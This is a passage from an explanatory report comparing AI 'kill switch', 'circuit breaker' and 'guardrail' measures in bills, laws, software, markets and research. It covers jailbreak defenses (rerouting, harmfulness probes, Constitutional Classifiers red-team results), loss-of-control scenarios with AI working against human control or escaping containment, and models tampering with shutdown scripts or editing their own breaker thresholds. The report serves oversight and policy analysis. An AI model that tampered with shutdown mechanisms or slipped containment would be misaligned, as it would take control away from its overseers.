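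A company falls under the bill only if it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, offers that technology to third parties through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A covered technology is an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary must update both definitions by rule every year, which can change who has to comply, but the bill does not provide for explaining what those companies must be able to do.

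The bill also gives the Secretary an emergency power to order a company to take proportionate action after a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action may include any of the four mandatory capabilities, and presumably throttling as well, so the government might order a company to slow a model down even though no rule had required the company to be able to do so.

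A company that receives an order must notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the agency must then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order stays in force. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, against $2 million a day for other violations. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed when someone tried to use it might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it within that time.

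Perez calls H.R. 9917 the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. He also notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

| Text | Term used | What has to stop | Who must build the means | Who can order or carry out the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | "Stop" button or similar procedure | A high-risk AI system, in a safe state | Provider | The deployer's overseers | Adopted in 2024 |
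| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Emergency shutdown | The technology's operation and the service to others | Nobody, though the minister may recommend it | Head of any central agency orders, company carries out | Adopted in 2020 |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Temporary suspension or recall | An AI system after a serious incident | Nobody expressly | Developers, providers and state agencies | In force since March 2026 |
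| California, SB 1047 | Full shutdown | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | Developers and some computing-cluster operators | Developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| United States, H.R. 9917 | Shut down | Not defined | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds | Secretary of Homeland Security orders, company carries out | Introduced in July 2026 |

### Arguments over the bill

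The sponsors' main argument is that no American law requires the companies building the most powerful models to be able to stop them. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) includes endorsements from several AI safety and policy groups and cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can monitor and shut down their agents will be able to sell them in riskier markets. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to expect companies to build such controls without a law.

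The press release describes a somewhat stronger bill than the text contains. The release says companies would have to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, whereas in the text throttling is something for the Secretary to consider. The release also presents the bill as a response to two events, the attack on Hugging Face and the government's action against Anthropic in June. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either. The bill's definition of an incident excludes events in structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test, although a lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet. The government's concern in June was a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, which doesn't obviously fit the definition either.

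Opponents misdescribe the bill too. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) says the bill would force companies to "embed" a kill switch in their AI systems. A CyberScoop opinion article, which warns that the problem will not be so simple to fix, says CISA would order companies to install the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The draft would require every covered company to maintain that capability without waiting for an order, and it doesn't specify that any component has to be inside the AI system. Government orders would cover only the use of the capability after an incident. A security engineer would have good reason to worry that an attacker might find a remote off-switch inside every model, but much less reason to worry about a company's ability to turn off its own servers.

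Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that kill-switch proposals are unclear applies only partly to H.R. 9917. The bill specifies fairly fully who may use the switch, naming the official, the people to consult and the court that hears appeals. It at least defines a trigger for when the switch may be used. It is least clear about what the switch turns off, offering only an undefined verb and three narrower actions.

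### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Clauses like these are rare. For his survey, Perez collected laws and other official texts whose main purpose is to regulate AI, from single American states up to international bodies, along with technical standards and company frameworks. He left out laws that only prohibit a kind of output and laws that regulate older activities in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law. He doesn't claim to have covered every jurisdiction.

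A provision counted as a binding stop if it gave someone the power to order an interruption of the system's operation or of the service, or obliged someone to carry one out or make one possible. Measures against a single user did not count, because the system keeps running for everybody else. That excluded, for example, a Chinese technical document under which a provider suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. By the same rule, the capability in H.R. 9917 to suspend a particular account would not be a stop, though the bill lists it beside shutting down.

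Seven of the forty instruments passed, and only three of those provide a way to stop a running system: the EU AI Act, Korea's 2020 framework act and Vietnam's law. The other four mostly restrict a service or its use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and let regulators suspend a service. Its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the relevant records. Korea's 2026 law qualified because an order to cease a violation could force a company to stop providing a system. California's AI Transparency Act qualified because a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running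 for other licensees.

The figure of seven in forty depends partly on how one counts the thirteen state laws on companion chatbots, which closely resemble one another and contain no stop. Perez gives them a single row in his table, and counting them as one instrument would make the figure seven in 28. The count of seven is also fairly generous, because it includes the Californian licensing rule and the Korean order to correct violations. The figure of three is more useful for anyone worried about a running agent, and it doesn't depend on how one counts the chatbot laws.

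The non-binding instruments add more terms. NIST's risk framework refers to mechanisms that "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system. The OECD's principles refer to overriding, repairing and decommissioning. A guidance-only annex to ISO/IEC 42001 mentions a rollback plan and turning features off. A company could follow any of these and still have a different mechanism from the one a regulator expects.

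### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most consequential government stop of 2026 was a June order under export-control law, which governs who may obtain sensitive technology. The order used none of these terms and did not call for a shutdown. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide three days after Fable 5's public release.

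The directive is unpublished, and the government has not stated its legal basis. Officials pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An executive order signed a week earlier could not have supplied such a process, because it expressly withheld authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

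The government obtained a termination of user access, in H.R. 9917's terms, because Anthropic kept the weights and later restored the service. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. Lieu's office also complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

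The episode suggests that governments can stop an AI system without a statute that mentions stopping one. The Commerce Department achieved what most kill-switch proposals aim for, at least with a model that one cooperative company hosts. But it lacked a way to make the stop narrow, a published reason and a set procedure for ending it. H.R. 9917 would help with the reasons, since the Secretary would have to report to Congress on the determination behind each order. Its requirement to be able to suspend particular users might also have pushed Anthropic towards a narrower stop, but the bill would not help with ending the stop.

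Also in June, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model under protest, at the government's request. That request had even less legal backing, because the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

### California's new plan and Britain's refusal

On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom signed an executive order. According to Ruskin (2026), in *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*, it centred on two AI laws and called for a panel of experts to make further recommendations. The order did not require anyone to build a shutdown mechanism. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers and listed the ideas under consideration, including requiring companies to develop "an emergency shutoff, or 'kill switch,' for frontier models".

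The recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown of dangerous AI models in an emergency. This differs from the September idea, which was to require companies to build a shutdown capability. If the legislature enacted only the state's power, California would have the same weakness as Korea, where officials can demand a shutdown but companies are not required to be able to perform one. The recommendations also call for "verified risk-containment protocols", which might include the missing capability.

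The drafters will also have to choose whether the shutdown power covers models or systems, because one model may serve thousands of systems, most of them harmless. Newsroom America refers to shutting down *models*, while Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) refers to *systems* that officials deem dangerous. The plan would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A bill should define this limit on development separately from the power to halt a deployed model. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

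The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The headline of Hale's report includes the remark that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States. The point has some force because a British switch could not stop a model on American servers, but a government could still require companies to be able to cut off service within its own territory, roughly as the Chinese rules do. Britain also had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so a shutdown duty would have needed its own law.

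### Whether state laws already require kill switches

Some compliance material tells companies that American states already require kill switches. KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) offers a template text file in which developers list an agent's spending limits, forbidden actions and shutdown steps. According to the page, Colorado, California, Texas and Illinois all have laws that mention a "kill switch" and a "human override".

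Perez's table of provisions does not support this for three of the four states. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions contains no halting provision. Its nearest equivalent to a "human override" is that, from January 2027, consumers can request human review of an adverse decision where that is commercially reasonable. A reviewer might reverse a loan refusal, but the system that made it would keep running. In Texas, the attorney general can seek an injunction against further violations, and state agencies can suspend a violator's licence to carry on an activity, but neither measure is aimed at an AI system. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and the state's AI Transparency Act has the licence rule described above. The survey does not cover Illinois, whose best-known AI statute concerns employment discrimination, an area of law the survey excludes.

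The template's own FAQ is more cautious, stating only that the Colorado law "requires impact assessments" and that the other three states have "active AI governance laws". The page calls itself an open standard, but no standards body has adopted it and its domain name is for sale.

The companion-chatbot laws do not require operators to end a conversation, even though the harm can be immediate. Twelve states require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid operators from discouraging a user from taking a break. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have gone further. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to keep the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed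 the exchange.

Colorado, Texas and California have no state "kill switch requirement" that a compliance officer could cite in an audit report. A company may still have good reasons to write down when its agents should stop, and the template could help with that.

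## Circuit breaker: four mechanisms under one name

A circuit breaker acts automatically, whereas most of the stops in these laws and bills require somebody to press a button or issue an order. A household breaker cuts the current when it rises above a safe level, and a person switches the breaker back on, ideally after finding the fault. To build or test one, an engineer needs to know its input (the current), its threshold, its action (breaking the circuit) and its reset.

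Writers on AI use "circuit breaker" for mechanisms from software engineering, stock exchanges, model training and incident response. The mechanisms differ in all four respects, and most leave the AI system running.

### A breaker between a program and a service

Software engineers use a circuit breaker to keep a program from repeatedly calling a service that has stopped working. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes it as a proxy, software that sits between the program and the service and passes requests on. The names of its three states follow the electrical device, so a *closed* circuit lets requests through and an *open* one blocks them.

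While the circuit is closed, the breaker counts recent failures. If too many occur within a set period, the circuit opens. The breaker then rejects every request immediately and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the circuit becomes *half-open*, and the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, the circuit closes and the count returns to zero. If any fail, the circuit opens again and the timer restarts.

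The archman.dev tutorial *Circuit Breaker* gives example settings of five failures in ten seconds, a 30-second timeout and one test request. Suppose the invoice-paying agent from the earlier example uses these settings and is trying to send a payment every two seconds when the bank's payment service goes down. The fifth failure comes eight seconds after the first and opens the circuit. For the next 30 seconds the breaker rejects each payment without contacting the bank, and then it lets one through as a test. If the outage lasts ten minutes, the bank receives about two dozen requests instead of 300, which makes it easier for the service to recover. Other breakers wait much less time before testing the service, such as the five-second default in a .NET software library from Microsoft.

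This breaker would not have stopped the fraud. The software recorded all forty payments to the fraudster as successful, so the failure count stayed at zero. The breaker protects the bank's service from too many requests, and it doesn't check who is being paid. An engineer could make it count something else, such as payments that break a company rule, but that would require a different input and a different threshold.

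Some of the recommended features would even be harmful in a fraud. Microsoft suggests that a breaker can record the requests it rejects and replay them once the service recovers. If the accountant discovered the fraud during an outage, the remaining payments might be among the requests waiting to be replayed. Microsoft also suggests that a program facing an open circuit might try another way of doing the same task. This is good design for a shopping website with an overloaded database, but when somebody is trying to stop an agent, it creates the same problem Perez identified with cutting off a single tool.

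An administrator can also force the circuit open by hand. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends the same override. A forced-open circuit is a manual stop between the agent and one of its tools.

### A pause for the whole stock market

American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls too far below its close on the previous trading day. The US regulator's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists three thresholds, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, the levels for Tuesday would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

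A fall through either of the first two levels halts trading across the market for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., but does not halt trading from then on. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The exchanges first ran these rules as a pilot programme. The Securities and Exchange Commission made them permanent at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in March 2022, in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

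The mechanism worked in a real crisis on 9 March 2020, when the market fell 7% at the opening and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Stacey Cunningham, then president of the NYSE, said the pause gives investors time to understand what is happening and make decisions, as ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* (2020) reported. The software pattern instead gives a failing service time to recover.

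The reset is less automatic than the halt. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that 15 minutes is a minimum. Each stock reopens through an auction that sets a new price, and for stocks listed on the NYSE a market maker may have to run the auction by hand, which can take longer. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so if the index reopens at 5,580 and keeps falling, trading continues until the index reaches 5,220.

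During a halt, traders can still enter many kinds of orders and cancel earlier ones. A trading agent could therefore keep sending orders for the whole 15 minutes, but the exchange would not execute them until trading reopened. The options exchanges also cancel any trade that happens after the halt starts, but this reversal is narrow because trades made while prices were falling before the halt still stand.

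A separate breaker covers single stocks. The exchanges calculate a price band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and don't allow trades outside it. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band's width depends on the stock's price and category, and for most stocks it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

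Neither breaker measures what any one trader is doing. A faulty trading agent could lose all its owner's money without moving the S&P 500 by 7%, which is one reason trading firms have kill functions for their own systems. But the market-wide breaker has a great advantage for regulation, because everyone knows the thresholds in advance and anyone with the price record can check whether a halt should have happened.

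### A change in the model's weights

In June 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to a method that has little to do with switches. The method, representation rerouting, is meant to stop a language model from producing harmful text even when a user has tricked it past its trained refusals. It works on the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which each layer converts the text. Many different tricks can lead a model to write bomb-making instructions, but the researchers reasoned that the representations behind the instructions would be similar each time.

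They trained the model further on two sets of examples. One contained harmful text, and the other contained ordinary conversations and proper refusals that the model should keep handling as before. For the harmful examples, the training compares the new model's representation with the original model's by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It penalises any similarity above zero, so the new representations move away from the ones that used to produce harmful text. For the ordinary examples, it penalises any distance between the new representation and the old. The total penalty at training step *t* out of *T* is

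L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain,

where α is a constant. The training therefore starts by working only on the rerouting and ends by giving both aims equal weight.

When the finished model begins to produce something harmful, its internal state no longer leads to a usable continuation, and the output tends to become a refusal or incoherent text. Across ten test settings, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for the Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3, reductions of 87% and 90%. The models' scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. The researchers also tested an agent with 100 requests for harmful tool calls. The method reduced compliance by more than 80%, even when they forced the model to begin its answer with the name of the tool.

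These are older results on small models, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. Other researchers later found the method considerably weaker against people who spread a harmful request over several turns, and against attacks tuned to the rerouting. The protection also depends on the training examples. A model trained only on cybercrime examples was less well protected against other kinds of harm than one trained on a broader category.

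The method has no operator and no reset, because the change is in the model's weights. Nobody sets a threshold while the model is running. To remove the change, a developer would have to retrain the model or go back to the earlier version. An auditor would have to attack the model and count the failures, since there would be no record of when the breaker had tripped unless the developer had added something to detect it. The method would not have helped with the invoices either, because it targets content a model should never produce, and payment instructions are not in that category.

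The same paper tests a second method that is much closer to an ordinary circuit breaker, because it has an input, a threshold that somebody chose, and a definite action that a program can log. A small classifier called a harmfulness probe reads the model's internal representations as the model produces each piece of text. If any piece scores above the threshold, the program stops generating and replaces the answer with a refusal. Averaged over the same five settings, attacks on the original Mistral model succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% against the better version of the probe and 11.2% against rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probe, so its test was easier than the one for rerouting.

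### Breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

The broadest use of the term comes from work on large-scale emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, and accidental ones, in which interactions among many systems cause the loss of control. For example, agents might compete for electricity or money too fast for people to intervene.

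Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalation for adversaries. Circuit breakers are set up in advance, act automatically and are easy to reset. Escalation is a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which needs approval from someone with authority and stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He reasons that separating the systems ends a runaway interaction, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever people do and may be waiting for them to relax. He compares the breakers to stock-market halts, the automatic disconnection of power grids and the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors.

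He also thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers now at fairly low cost, because they resemble safety mechanisms that people already accept. Preparing for escalation, by contrast, requires the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security.

The distinction matters mainly for the reset. A software breaker that lets a trial request through every 30 seconds is harmless when the problem is an overloaded server, but each trial gives an agent that is trying to escape another chance. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat essentially restores the original situation, and he recommends that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" even after an accident.

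The distinction is harder to use when deciding what to do first. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, so it could hardly have classified the attackers' intentions. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and accepts that the two types can overlap. It would probably be more practical to let the breaker trip in either case and classify the incident before anyone resets the breaker.

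Several measures that Gruetzemacher lists as circuit breakers don't fit his own description. At the level of a single facility, automated kill switches and limits on how fast systems may make decisions are automatic, but he also lists checkpoints where a person must approve an action. At the national level, he lists a regulator's authority to order emergency shutdowns, which somebody has to decide to use, as under the Korean statute. One of his accidental scenarios, a gradual loss of control over many years as institutions come to depend on AI, has no sudden change that could trip a breaker.

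He is also cautious about breakers for the most severe incidents, where containment would mean shutting down power or other critical infrastructure. A false alarm could then be catastrophic. He makes an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case an incident has already left people unable to act.

### When a glossary treats it as a kill switch

Vendors of AI governance software often treat "circuit breaker" and "kill switch" as equivalent. Roval AI's *AI agent governance glossary* defines a circuit breaker as an automated mechanism that halts an agent when policy violations or anomalies exceed a threshold and blocks all further tool calls until an administrator reviews the case. It calls this mechanism "the runtime kill switch required by EU AI Act Article 14".

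But Article 14 requires a stop that human overseers can use, which an automatic breaker alone does not provide. A company that supplied only a stop button might comply with the article but would not have a circuit breaker as Roval AI defines it.

Other writers relate the terms differently. PointGuard AI treats circuit breakers that trip on an agent's behaviour as one kind of kill switch, at the opposite end of a range from a plain disable button. Gruetzemacher instead counts automated kill switches as one kind of circuit breaker. The terms overlap, since a mechanism that shuts an agent down completely when a condition is met could reasonably be called either. But "circuit breaker" does not fit a button that only a person can press, nor does "kill switch" really fit a 30-second pause in calls to one bank.

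Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of an AI system. Two bodies under China's internet regulator published the framework with an official English translation, so the English term is their own. "One-click control" appears to mean a manual stop, which would make the circuit breaker its automatic counterpart, but the phrase doesn't specify what trips the breaker or what it interrupts.

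The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. The standards committee TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the framework's first version. If "circuit breaker" appeared in a binding standard, Chinese developers would need to know which of these mechanisms to build.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out at a national cybersecurity event in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework treats models tampering with shutdown scripts as a challenge to keeping AI interruptible. The same concern applies to circuit breakers, because an agent that can edit its own failure count or threshold can keep the circuit closed.

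### Whether "automatic interruption" is enough

The obvious common element is that something interrupts an activity automatically when a condition is met. The table compares the mechanisms on that basis.

| Mechanism | Input | Threshold | Action | Reset | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software pattern | Failed calls to a service | For example, five in ten seconds | Rejects further calls | Timer and trial requests, or an administrator | The calling program |
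| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7%, 13% or 20% | Halts trading | Auction after at least 15 minutes, or the next trading day | Traders' systems and much order entry |
| Rerouting (Zou and colleagues) | None measured at runtime | None | Harmful text breaks off or becomes incoherent | None | The model and the agent program |
| Harmfulness probe (Zou and colleagues) | The model's internal representations | A classifier score | Ends the answer and substitutes a refusal | The next request starts afresh | The model and the agent program |
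| Incident response (Gruetzemacher) | Speed and interaction of AI systems | Not specified | Anything from a rate limit to an international shutdown | Quick, with a period in safe mode | Depends on the measure |

As a definition, the common element excludes some uses and covers far too much else. Rerouting barely fits, because nothing checks a condition while the model runs. A shutdown that a regulator has to order doesn't fit at all. Yet a phone that locks after several wrong passcodes would qualify, and so would an agent program that ends every task after 100 steps. The definition would also cover the "deterministic circuit breakers" that *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes for use before a model's release. These yes-or-no checks block the release if the model fails any critical safety requirement, so they would not interrupt an agent already at work.

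A definition this loose would be little help to a buyer. One supplier's breaker could block calls to the bank for 30 seconds after five timeouts, while another's could respond to a single suspicious payment by blocking every tool until an administrator has investigated. Both would interrupt the agent automatically on a condition, but only the second would help against the fraudster.

A usable definition would therefore require anyone who claims to have a circuit breaker to state its input, threshold, action and reset, and what happens if the breaker itself fails. Gruetzemacher wants a failed breaker to leave the system disconnected. Roval AI's glossary defines the opposite design, "fail-open", in which a faulty monitor lets requests through unchecked so that the application stays available. Disconnection is clearly better for payments, but letting messages through might well be safer for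 an agent that passes alarms from patient monitors to nurses.

The company with the invoices could write its own breaker in these terms. If the agent has already sent three payments in one day to accounts whose details changed within the past week, the payment interface rejects all its further payments until a named member of the finance team has telephoned the suppliers. The interface also rejects payments if the monitoring fails. That breaker would have stopped the agent after three fraudulent payments instead of forty. It would also stop the agent on a day when several honest suppliers had recently changed banks, so the company would have to decide how many such interruptions to accept.

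## Guardrail: from a software filter to an agreement between states

Many engineers would call the invoice company's payment rule a guardrail as well as a circuit breaker, because it rejects certain payments between the agent and the bank. A guardrail on a road limits where a car can go without stopping it, so the word suits software that refuses one request and lets the next one through. But people also use "guardrail" for a model's trained refusals, a clause in a contract, a statute, and an understanding between two presidents. Different people control each of these limits, and a test that works for one may be useless for another.

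### A check on requests, answers and tool calls

In its narrowest sense, a guardrail is a program that inspects what goes into a model or comes out of it while the system is running. Suppose an accountant types a request to the invoice agent. The text first goes through an input filter, often a classifier that scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output filter scores that too. If the answer contains an instruction to call a tool, a third check can compare the instruction with a list of rules, such as a maximum payment of €10,000, before the agent program calls the tool.

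Whoever runs the checks, either the deployer or the model provider, sets the thresholds and rules. Whoever administers the software can also switch it off, as OpenAI did with some safeguards before the ExploitGym test. An auditor can test the system fairly simply by sending it a set of harmful and harmless requests and counting what it blocks.

Unlike a payment limit, which either applies or doesn't, a classifier makes two kinds of mistake. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. A supplier who quotes only one rate has said very little about how well the filter works, since a filter that blocked everything would never miss a harmful request.

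### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. A company receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| All requests | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The filter allows 98% of harmless requests, but about two-thirds of its blocks are wrong because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If 10% of requests were harmful, it would make 9,500 correct blocks and 1,800 wrong ones. A buyer therefore can't tell from the filter's error rates alone how often a block will be justified.

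Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This filter makes the right decision on about 98% of requests, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right on 99%.

Raising the threshold would reduce the wrong blocks but let more harmful requests through. Which error matters more depends on what the filter protects. Fifty rude messages are a nuisance to a retailer, whereas fifty fraudulent payments could bankrupt a small company. Staff who see 1,980 wrong blocks may also start looking for a way around the filter.

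### What two evaluations found

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested input and output filters meant mainly to stop the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Of 10,000 prompts the researchers generated to trick the model into answering harmful questions, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

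An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version was less strict. Anthropic opened it to the public for a week in an eight-level challenge, and four of the 339 participants got past every level.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), ran a low-compute check on every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would give the company in the example about 50 wrong blocks instead of 1,980. Testers found one high-risk weakness in 1,700 hours of attempted attacks.

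These are good results, but the developer tested its own product on a subject that ordinary users seldom ask about. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself during the July 2026 attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the team turned to an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

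### Refusals that come from training

Delangue's word "safeguards" could mean that a filter blocked his team or that the model itself refused. The difference would have mattered during the attack, because a provider can exempt one trusted customer from a filter within minutes, but changing a trained refusal usually means supplying a different version of the model.

A developer trains a model to refuse by showing it many examples of requests it should decline, with suitable replies, and adjusting the weights until it tends to respond the same way to similar requests. This limit is in the weights, like the rerouting that Zou and colleagues called a circuit breaker, so an auditor can judge it only by the model's answers.

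The developer sets this limit, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken it by training the model further. Only the provider holds the weights of a hosted model, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can weaken the limit in a model whose weights are published.

In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of the attacks succeeded against the model without filters, so its trained behaviour alone stopped only about 14%. An auditor who tests the complete product would see the combined result of training and filters. If the deployer later moved the model to a platform without the filters, the audit would no longer apply, although the deployer could still truthfully say that the model had guardrails.

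System prompts, the standing instructions that OpenAI also counts as guardrails, are an intermediate case. Like training, they work only if the model follows them, but a deployer can change them within seconds. An auditor therefore needs to know which model was in use and which version of the instructions was in force.

### The contract between Anthropic and the defence department

A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model. It does not block forbidden requests unless the supplier also enforces it with a filter or by training the model to refuse them.

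Such a policy caused the best-known guardrail dispute of 2026, between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

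Writers have used different terms for the two prohibitions. ASIS International called them "guardrails" in its headline *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Anthropic's chief executive called them "safeguards" when he explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The legal texts use plainer terms. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) has a heading "Usage Restrictions", the judge used the same phrase in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, and the Yale Journal on Regulation wrote of "restrictions on the use" of the model.

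"Guardrails" had other meanings in the same dispute. Amodei used it for the protections that fully autonomous weapons would need, which he said "don't exist today". A department memorandum used it for part of the software, warning that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". The Pentagon's central demand was for a contract term, but a reader who saw only the headline might think it wanted a filter switched off.

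The relationship between the clause and the software mattered in court because the government relied on a 2018 law on supply-chain risk, which covers the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. A clause alone cannot manipulate a product, and Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

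Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. The majority's reasoning seems to apply to every supplier that trains new versions of its model, since any of them could change the model's behaviour, even one that has accepted "any lawful use". In August, a district court had set aside a separate designation under a narrower statute, so the label in this case depended heavily on the statutory definition of the risk.

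A supplier and its customer agree on the limits in a contract. The supplier can waive them, and the customer can refuse to sign or go elsewhere. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards for use in the Pentagon's unclassified systems. An auditor can read these limits in minutes, but needs records of how the customer used the model to check compliance. Those records would be hard for an outsider to get from a military network.

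The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide on them. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

### Laws that officials call guardrails

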